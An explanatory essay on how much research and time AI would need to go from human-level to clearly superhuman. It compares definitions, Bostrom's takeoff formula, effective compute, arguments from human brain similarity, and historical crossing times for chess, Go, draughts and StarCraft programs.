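# From human-level to clearly superhuman AI: how much research the step would take

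## The question and the terms it depends on

Human-level AI does cognitive work about as well as people do. Superintelligence, or clearly superhuman AI, is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how long the step from one to the other would take and how much research it would need. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Katja Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to go from matching a normal human to matching Einstein.

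Grace, who works at the research project AI Impacts, expected a long stretch between AI with the competence of a minimum-wage worker and AI with the competence of an AI researcher. Programs for chess and other games had taken decades to go from beginner to champion, and a general AI would combine many such skills. If AI passes through the human range slowly in each skill, and at different times in different skills, its overall competence should not rise much faster than its individual skills. She was not very confident in this, partly because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more training data.

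The rival answer is that AI would surpass Einstein almost as soon as it matched any human at all. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One argument for it, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) retells it in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, is that Einstein and the village idiot have rather similar minds, and a superintelligence would differ from both as much as they differ from a mouse or a bacterium. Bostrom (1998) also argued, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that once AI reached human level, AIs would help build better AIs, funding would surge, and developers could copy a skill from one AI to another without new training. Even without new software, processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would soon run the same mind many times faster.

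### Two distances

Grace and Bostrom asked slightly different questions. Grace's question ends at Einstein, so it concerns the distance from an ordinary human to the best human. That distance lies inside the human range, the span of performance on a task from a beginner or weak performer to the best person. Bostrom asked in his book how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, which adds the distance from the best human to clearly superhuman AI.

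The two distances need not be similar. AI might take decades to get from the typical mathematician to the best one, and then progress much faster because by then it could also do AI research. Or it might cross the human range in a year and slow down at the top, where it has no better human work to learn from. A narrow human range does not make the distance beyond it short. On Bostrom's picture that distance is enormous, and AI would cover it quickly only if something sped up its progress. The comparison with the village idiot therefore supports a quick passage to Einstein, but a quick passage beyond him depends on the argument that AI will improve AI.

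Comparisons of human brains and histories of game-playing programs mainly bear on the distance between ordinary people and the best. The record of general AI models bears on that distance too, and on the start of the distance beyond it in fields where models have already passed the experts. Estimates in computing power cover both distances, because forecasters measure how fast AI moves through the human range and then extrapolate past the top. Estimates in years of human research mostly concern the distance beyond the best human. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), for example, starts from an AI that already equals the best human coder. Surveys of AI researchers also concern that distance, because they typically start from machines that outperform humans at every task. Measurements inside AI companies of how much AI speeds up research bear on the pace over either distance, but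 they matter most beyond the best human, where AI would do most of the research.

### What counts as human-level

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, explained that people call the term "human-level" misleading because an AI's skills develop at different rates. By the time the slowest reaches human level, others are far past it, as arithmetic already was in 2015. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for human-level AI, to already be superhuman at many tasks.

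This complicates any measurement of crossing time, the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. Suppose AI takes twenty years to cross the range in every skill, but starts on most skills long before the last one. If we measure from when AI reaches the ordinary human level in the last skill, most of the progress will already have happened. The remaining wait may still be long, because AI has yet to reach the top of the range in that skill, but only a few skills will be left.

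Definitions also differ over which humans AI has to match. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a separate milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast that starts from the median human has to cover the gap between ordinary people and top experts, so it should be longer than one that starts from top experts, even if both forecasters expect the same future. Wording can also shift survey answers by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation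 of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

Cost, which Grace put in the title of the essay, also matters. An AI that equals a good researcher but costs a thousand times the salary will not add much to the world's research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts research as automatable only if AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". The AI Futures Project also limits running costs. To meet its milestone for matching the best AI researchers, an AI may use only 1% of the company's computing power. AI could match people several years before it can do so at the same cost. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars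 in six years.

### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom (2014) defined superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) quotes this definition and calls it fuzzy. Bostrom's 1998 definition was a little more specific. It required an intellect far ahead of the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example).

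Google DeepMind's report, by Genewein and colleagues, defines a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Such a group might, for example, be tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

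The AI Futures Project goes back to individuals but supplies a number. The gap between a superintelligence and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure the gaps, the forecasters imagine drawing endlessly from the process that produced the relevant human population, for example by sampling parallel Earths, and find what share of those people the AI would beat. They convert the share into standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of spread; in a normal distribution about 16% of people lie more than one SD above the average. If *s* stands for SDs above the median, the rule is

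*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

Because the median is zero, the AI must be three times as many standard deviations (SDs) above it as the best human is. If the best human is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 SDs above the median, the AI must be about 9.3 SDs above it, a level that roughly one person in a hundred billion billion would reach.

These definitions set different thresholds, and it is not obvious which one AI would reach first. A million copies of an AI exactly as good as the best human in every field would not meet the AI Futures Project's definition, because no copy is better than the best human. Yet together the copies might well outdo tens of thousands of experts and so meet Google DeepMind's definition, which explicitly allows a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Bostrom's definition contains no number, so two people could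 watch the same system and disagree about whether it was superintelligent. A forecast of "superintelligence within a year" means little until the forecaster specifies which definition applies.

### Calendar time and research effort

Bostrom's book relates the speed of progress to the work behind it with a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, or how little each unit of effort achieves. If recalcitrance stays constant, a given advance takes a fixed amount of research effort, and the calendar time depends on how fast somebody supplies it. An advance that takes 1,000 researcher-years will occupy 100 researchers for ten years. If AI adds the equivalent of 900 more researchers, the same advance takes one year.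 (Real research divides up less neatly than this, since some experiments have to wait for others.)

A forecast can therefore give both a very long and a very short time for the same step. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that does the best AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies, to an AI vastly better at research than any human. Their median estimate was 19 years if humans did all the work and computing power did not increase. Their projected dates for the two milestones were about four months apart, because they expected AI to do most of the work.

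Whether anything like this happens depends on how effort and recalcitrance change along the way. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and attention, and later because the AI would supply most of the effort. He called the point where that begins the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example of how far away a crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvements would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

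Benthall writes the effort as *αI* + *β*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *αI* its own contribution and *β* that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy discoveries first, growth settles to a linear pace and there is no explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would more likely hold steady or fall around human level, partly because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. A participant in the reading group objected that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection now looks stronger than Bostrom's argument about reading the internet, because language models train on vast amounts of internet text from the start.

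Benthall also complains that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends the formula as a toy model that does not treat intelligence as a well-defined single quantity. That seems fair, but we cannot calculate a duration from a toy model without units.

Bostrom gave durations for the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human-level to clearly superhuman. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Later writers use these terms more loosely. One AI Futures Project forecaster calls a takeoff "fast" if superintelligence arrives less than a year after coding is fully automated. Most of that range would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

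### Effective compute

Calendar time depends heavily on who does the research, so forecasters often measure the gap in effective compute instead. Effective compute is computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so a method that gets the same result from half the compute doubles the efficiency.

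*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples every year, so a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. A company that kept the same 10,000 chips would have about ten times the effective compute, an increase of one order of magnitude. If it had also increased its number of chips tenfold, its effective compute would have grown about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues estimate the actual growth in effective compute at roughly one order of magnitude a year.

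Effective compute is an imprecise unit because measured efficiency gains depend on the scale of training and the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who train the largest models have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those who train small models have gained far less. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, but the factor for a much larger model would probably be different.

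It is also uncertain how much a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's skill. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities. Within the human range, forecasters can check their estimates against people's scores. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* addresses the harder case, the returns to further improvement once AIs match top humans, and describes its answer as speculative.

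## What the similarity of human brains shows

People argued from anatomy about the width of the human range before anyone tried to measure it in effective compute. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a diagram he often drew in lectures on AI. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks only minor genetic "engine tweaks" may separate them. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

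An argument about the speed of AI grew out of this picture:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design, compared with the brains of other animals or with other minds that could exist.
2. The village idiot and Einstein are therefore close together on any scale that covers all possible minds.
3. AI moves up that scale without slowing down when it reaches humans.
4. So AI will pass the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession.

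Yudkowsky's essay contains only the first two steps. He wanted to show how much room there may be above Einstein, and he gave no dates. The blogger Scott Alexander added the rest in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He argued that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, for all we know it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

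The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rejected the second step. At a conference in 2006, he said of Yudkowsky's diagram that Einstein should be far off to the right. It is hard to say who was correct, because the line has no units. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes two things the line could measure, which are performance on tasks people care about and the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. Einstein might be far from the village idiot in performance but close in difficulty, or the reverse. The conclusion about the speed of AI progress depends on the difficulty, which a list of shared brain parts does not measure.

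### Humans and chimpanzees

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases a second argument on the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Human brains have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that they are three or four times larger. They have no extra "engineering" module that explains why humans can go to the moon and chimpanzees cannot. The supplement compares this jump in ability to nuclear fission, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases on average slightly less than one further neutron, and runs away if it releases slightly more than one. AI might also improve smoothly until a little more of the same produces an enormous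 change.

The two arguments are in tension. If chimpanzee and human brains can look so alike yet differ so much in ability, then similar anatomy is poor evidence that the village idiot and Einstein are close in ability. Yudkowsky could answer that the anatomical differences between the species, though modest, are far larger than any between two people. That is surely true, but we would also need to know how much ability each difference adds.

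The supplement's figures make size alone look like an unlikely trigger. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That increase equals more than five successive enlargements, each as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but no single enlargement produced anything like the gap between the species. According to the supplement, nobody knows where the thresholds are. The next factor of three or four might be enough, or AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Given this uncertainty, the chimpanzee comparison is a reason to take the possibility of sudden progress seriously, but it does not help much in estimating when that progress would happen or how fast it would be.

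*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes a different objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Evolution selects for fitness, and any gain in intelligence is a by-product. An ape that could do a little science would not have had many more offspring, so easy improvements of that kind could go unused for millions of years and then arrive together once they began to increase fitness. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. This seems right if developers are aiming at the abilities that matter, but if they spend years improving scores on the wrong tests, they could also miss easy improvements. Richard Ngo (2020) critically examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

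### Better instances of one design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agreed that human brains are very similar, but denied that this similarity shows how hard it is to build a better one. The smartest people may be better instances of the same design.

She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. An enthusiast building a car from scratch has almost matched the slowest, and reasons that since the rocket cars are all so similar, the home-made one will soon be fast too. But the slowest rocket car has a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because the car already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs. The home-made car contains very little of that work, and could need another two centuries of it.

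Grace also applies the narrow-range argument to an extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but this was no sign that it was about to pass living humans. A reader objected that dead brains lack the most important thing, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed and replied that this was her point, because it shows that brains can differ in important ways that are not visible in their structure. Intelligent and unintelligent brains may also differ in such ways.

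Her explanation for why people vary so much is the balance between harmful mutations and natural selection. Every generation adds new mutations, and selection removes them because their carriers have fewer surviving children. Suppose that each child has one new harmful mutation, and that each mutation a person carries reduces the expected number of surviving children by 1%. In a simple model, mutations accumulate until selection removes them as fast as they appear, which happens when the average person carries

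new mutations per child / cost of each mutation = 1 / 0.01 = 100.

The number of mutations varies by chance around that average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so one person might have 90 and another 110. If the mutations also impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence. We would see this range of ability whether better brain designs were easy or nearly impossible to find, so the range is weak evidence either way.

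Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, looked for the rare variants that would be expected if human intelligence varies because of a balance between mutation and selection. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, and standard genetic studies of unrelated people mostly detect common ones. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, including rare variants, so the researchers compared about 20,000 members of a Scottish family study. Common variants explained about 23% of the differences in intelligence, and additional genetic effects shared by relatives explained another 31%. They say a substantial contribution from rare variants is consistent with a balance between mutation and selection. This supports Grace's argument, but it does not establish that harmful mutations cause most of the variation.

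Grace noted that we could still learn something about design from the human range if the damage from a typical mutation happened to correspond to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. She gave no reason to expect this, and it would be a strange coincidence.

### Readers' objections

A reader commenting on Grace's essay suspected that an AI with the visual perception of a mammal would be most of the way to superhuman. The reader argued that selection for intelligence was probably never very strong between the first mammals and the first humans, so our cognitive algorithms cannot be very different from those of other mammals. The reader would not have been surprised if one chimpanzee in 10,000 matched a person with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns.

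Grace conceded that if selection was weak, the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human should be fairly small, because that distance comes from design, unlike the distance between two humans. But if the human range is wide, she said, AI might still take a long time to get from a chimpanzee's level to Einstein's. She also doubted that selection had been weak. She argued that if general intelligence were useless until it was nearly human, as the reader thought, animals should have either a lot of it or none, as with flight. But they seem to range across a spectrum.

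The same reader thought AI might need only one more major insight. Grace knew of very few cases where a single insight had brought sharp progress in anything important. She was looking across all of technology for abrupt advances worth at least 15 years of ordinary progress, and so far knew of about five.

Someone raised what I think is a better objection by asking whether computers might quickly become better instances of their own design. The range a design allows could be much wider than the range of humans who happen to exist.

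In the example with 100 mutations, a person with none would be ten standard deviations above the average, far beyond anyone alive. Grace replied that in engineering, it is rare for every existing copy of a good design to be broken. If an easy repair would improve the best existing AI, somebody would probably have made that repair already. This argument works well for hand-written programs but is less convincing for today's models, because developers can often improve a model without a new design by training it for longer or on better data.

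### How far apart people are

Grace's reply leaves open how wide the human range is. The psychologist David Wechsler tried to measure it in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's review, Wechsler collected some ninety sets of measurements and, in each, divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the second. The ratio was 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. On scales like these, people at the extremes often differ only two- to threefold, which seems to favour Yudkowsky's diagram.

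Stephenson accepted the figures for bodies but not for minds. On an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, an eightfold difference. A longer test would widen the gap, and a broader group of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. Wechsler's ratio of 2.30 for IQ is even less informative, because testers set the average and spread of IQ scores by convention.

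AI Impacts lists other wide gaps. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Such wide gaps in performance are compatible with small differences in individual abilities. If output in a job is the product of four abilities that each vary 2.5-fold, it can vary almost fortyfold. Wechsler thought that geniuses differ only slightly in capacity from other superior people, and that this slight difference produces a vast difference in what they achieve.

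### Alexander's four explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence of slow progress in chess. He considered four ways to reconcile the two, starting with Grace's own, that harmful mutations explain why people differ. He accepted this, but a mouse still seemed to him immeasurably further from the average person than the average person is from Einstein, so he thought AI should still spend most of its time below the human range.

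Perhaps people are bad at chess, since brains evolved for other things. Alexander compares a person playing chess to a child whose parents have locked an expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which manages a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. Weak players would be running a similarly slow imitation of a chess computer, while masters, who report just seeing patterns on the board, would have found a way to use more of the brain's power. The worst human play might then be close to the worst play possible, and the human range in chess would be very wide. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses the abilities that brains evolved for, recognizing objects and moving around them. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers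 and the best.

Alexander's next idea was that programs are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, and only their average falls in the human range. A self-driving car has superhuman reflexes and never gets lost, but it copes badly with ice or with animals on the road, so on average it ranks among human drivers. Alexander found it surprising that the average would land there so often. One of his readers gave a good answer, which was that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where both have a chance, and not, for example, at compiling spreadsheets. This would explain why we notice so many close contests, but not why chess programs, once in the human range, took decades to leave it.

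Alexander thought the best-fitting explanation was that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the human range is immense. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on an intelligence scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that starts from zero and gains four points a year matches the chimpanzee after five years and Einstein after fifty, and spends more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. Mutations could produce such a range because humans are so far above other animals that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still far more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

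Alexander looked for support in brain sizes and found a little. Brains in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. On this crude measure, the spread among the men (450) is nearly as wide as the gap between the largest chimpanzee brain and the smallest of the men's (550). But the result of such comparisons depends heavily on the choice of scale. The encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller when measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5).

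If Alexander is right, AI improving at a steady pace would cross the human range slowly, but the pace may not be steady. His view also implies that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He noted that AI in 2017 did not behave like this, since building a better chess engine still took a lot of work.

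### What a doubled brain would do

Grace made a rough estimate of how well human intelligence scales with brain size, to compare it with how chess programs scale with hardware. The programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Elo ratings measure the skill of game players, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A player with a 300-point advantage scores about 85%.

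Her estimate has three steps. The SD of brain size is about 10% of the average, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is

ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7 SDs of brain size.

The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about 1/3, so people one SD above average in brain size are on average a third of an SD above average in intelligence. Seven SDs of brain size therefore correspond to about 2 SDs of intelligence. To convert those 2 SDs into chess performance, Grace used an estimate of 300 Elo points from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, a figure she called unjustified. She checked it by taking one SD of chess performance as about 2,000/7, or roughly 300 points, and assuming that intelligence accounts for half of the variation.

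A 2,000-point climb from beginner to world champion takes about seven doublings at 300 points per doubling, and between 33 and 67 at 30 to 60 points. AI could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did if it came to scale like human brains and if hardware mattered a lot compared with software. Grace described both conditions as open questions.

The correlation between brain size and intelligence is now better known, and it is a little lower than Grace assumed. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method, most reasonable choices gave a figure in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. At 0.24, doubling brain size yields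 about 1.7 SDs of intelligence and 250 Elo points, which would not change Grace's comparison much.

There is now evidence beyond the correlation that larger brains make people smarter. Lee and Morris (2025), in a review of genetic research on intelligence, report that the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, which rules out many differences between families as the explanation. They also describe a genetic test of whether brain size affects intelligence or the reverse. If brain size affects intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, but variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, since they may work in some other way. In one study, all 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction.

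But the pattern weakens in larger studies, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men's and women's brains differ substantially in average size, but their average intelligence differs very little or not at all, probably because other features of the brain compensate. So an engineer who doubled the size of a brain without adding the right neurons or connections might gain much less than 2 SDs.

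The biggest weakness is the extrapolation to 7 SDs. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 700 billion would be that far above average, so nobody has observed what such a brain can do. The men in Alexander's sample spanned less than 4 SDs from smallest to largest, and Grace had to assume that the slope within this range continues far outside it. Chimpanzees give a rough check in the other direction. Their brains are a third or a quarter the size of a human's, so by the same calculation their intelligence should be four or five SDs below the average person's, which is within the human range. But chimpanzees do not acquire human language or build machines, so either the slope gets steeper or the species differ in much more than brain size.

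The conversion to chess is also imprecise. Grace's 300 points follow if the correlation between intelligence and chess performance is one half. If intelligence instead explains half of the variance, which is what "explains half" usually means, the correlation is about 0.7 and the figure is a little over 400 points. People's ratings also reflect practice as well as talent. A reader of Grace's essay compared this to giving a language model specialized training on British history, which could create a large gap between the model before and after training even if its general ability had not changed.

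### What biology can say about the effort of design

AI Impacts gives two examples of biological findings that would be more informative about design than the existence of a human range. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would probably be fairly easy to discover. If people became substantially smarter by using more energy for thought, that would suggest large returns to scale. The research on brain volume comes closest to the second kind of evidence, and it suggests that size helps within the human range.

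Biology also shows that a brain small enough to fit in a human skull can have Einstein's abilities, and the genetics suggests that the same design could support abilities beyond his. But we cannot infer from this how much research an AI developer would need to reach such abilities. Evolution's progress cannot be converted into researcher-years, and AI developers start from their own systems rather than from a working human brain with a few faults to repair. Those systems may improve with more hardware and training, or they may need a new idea at every step.

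## How long narrow AI took to go from beginner to champion

Some programs have gone from beginner to champion at a single task, so we can look up how long they took. AI Impacts did this for several tasks, mostly in 2020. For each task, it chose one level of performance for human beginners and another for the best humans, then counted the years from when a program first reached the lower level to when one first reached the higher. It also noted how long programs took to reach the beginner level and how long they kept improving after they passed the best humans.

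| Task | Bottom level and date | Top level and date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, about 800 Elo, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 (about 40 from 1,300 to 2,800 Elo) |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beats novices, about 1956 | Draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
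| StarCraft (video game) | Beats someone who has just learned the game, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (eye disease) | Just below eye specialists, 1996 | Level with eye specialists, 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

In the games, programs spent much longer inside the human range than below it. The reverse should have happened if the village idiot and Einstein were close together on the path that AI follows, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. The first program to play a complete game of chess already played about as well as a beginner, and its successors needed half a century to pass the champions. In draughts, programs took about five years to reach the beginner's level and 38 more to reach the top. Only ImageNet resembles the diagram, since image recognition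 took at least 14 years of work to match untrained people and three more to cross the human range.

Other games took decades too. Grace estimated about twenty years for backgammon. In limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, programs went from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that borrowed AI Impacts' template.

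### Chess

The early chess dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 800-point rating for the 1957 program from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph, by L. Stephen Coles, puts a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, which can hardly be right if the 1957 program was the first to play a complete game. The estimate that machines took forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800 points also comes from Coles's graph.

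Records of chess programs' strength improve in the 1980s, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association began to rate programs from large numbers of games. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the association's top program in 1984 at 1,631 points, a little above the average player's 1,500. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than both Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,851 and the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Progress was smooth, and in *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts found only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018. The jump was worth about four years of ordinary progress, and new test hardware caused part of it.

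Most people would date the end of the contest to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, but AI Impacts preferred 2006 because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 specialized chess processors, while the Swedish association tested programs on ordinary computers, so 2006 is also the better date for when AI matched people at a reasonable price.

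The choice of beginner matters more. From 1957 to 2006, chess programs gained about 43 points a year. At that pace, they would have needed about 33 years to go from the average player to the best, and 16 years from 2,200 points, which is professional level according to AI Impacts' source. Estimates of how long chess took therefore range from 16 to 49 years, depending on which humans we start from.

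After chess programs passed the human champions, they kept improving at close to their earlier pace. The best rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, although these later ratings come from games between programs. By then the best program was about as far above Carlsen as Carlsen was above a 2,200-point professional. If we loosely apply the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires twice that lead, a clearly superhuman chess program would need about 4,250 points. At 47 points a year, getting there from Carlsen's level would take 29 years, nearly twice as long as programs took to get from 2,200 to his level.

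### Go

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own ranks above these. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra piece that the weaker player may place before the game starts.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Nobody knows exactly when programs passed human beginners, because early programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, which suggest that it happened before 1987. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so 2017 seems a safe date for when programs passed the best human.

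For most of that time progress was steady but slow. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the evidence came from a contest in which the best program played young teenagers of about 6 dan. The handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall during another three-year stretch. At one stone a year, the 36 steps from 30 kyu to 7 dan would take 36 years.

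When AlphaGo arrived, Go programs went from never having won a professional game to overwhelming world champion in six months, according to Alexander's 2017 account. This is compatible with Grace's thirty years, because the six months cover only the stretch from professional to champion. But the shorter figure is more worrying for anyone who plans to wait until AI is as good as a competent professional before preparing for what comes next.

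A sudden increase in effort probably explains much of the difference. Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs before 2013, whereas DeepMind was a well-funded company. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. If each stone of improvement takes a certain amount of work, a company that does decades' worth of work in a year will gain many stones in that year.

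### How firm the other dates are

Draughts programs took 33 years to go from beginner to champion, even counting from 1961, the latest plausible starting date. Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television in 1956, and according to a later history it easily beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook became champion without having beaten Tinsley, so it was at best about his equal. These dates come mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns of discrepancies between the Wikipedia articles.

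The estimate for StarCraft is less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, though its start and end dates are 20 years apart. The start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original 1998 game. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar won a match at the sequel, StarCraft II. Its opponent, MaNa, had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, so this was not yet the top of the human range. How well AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

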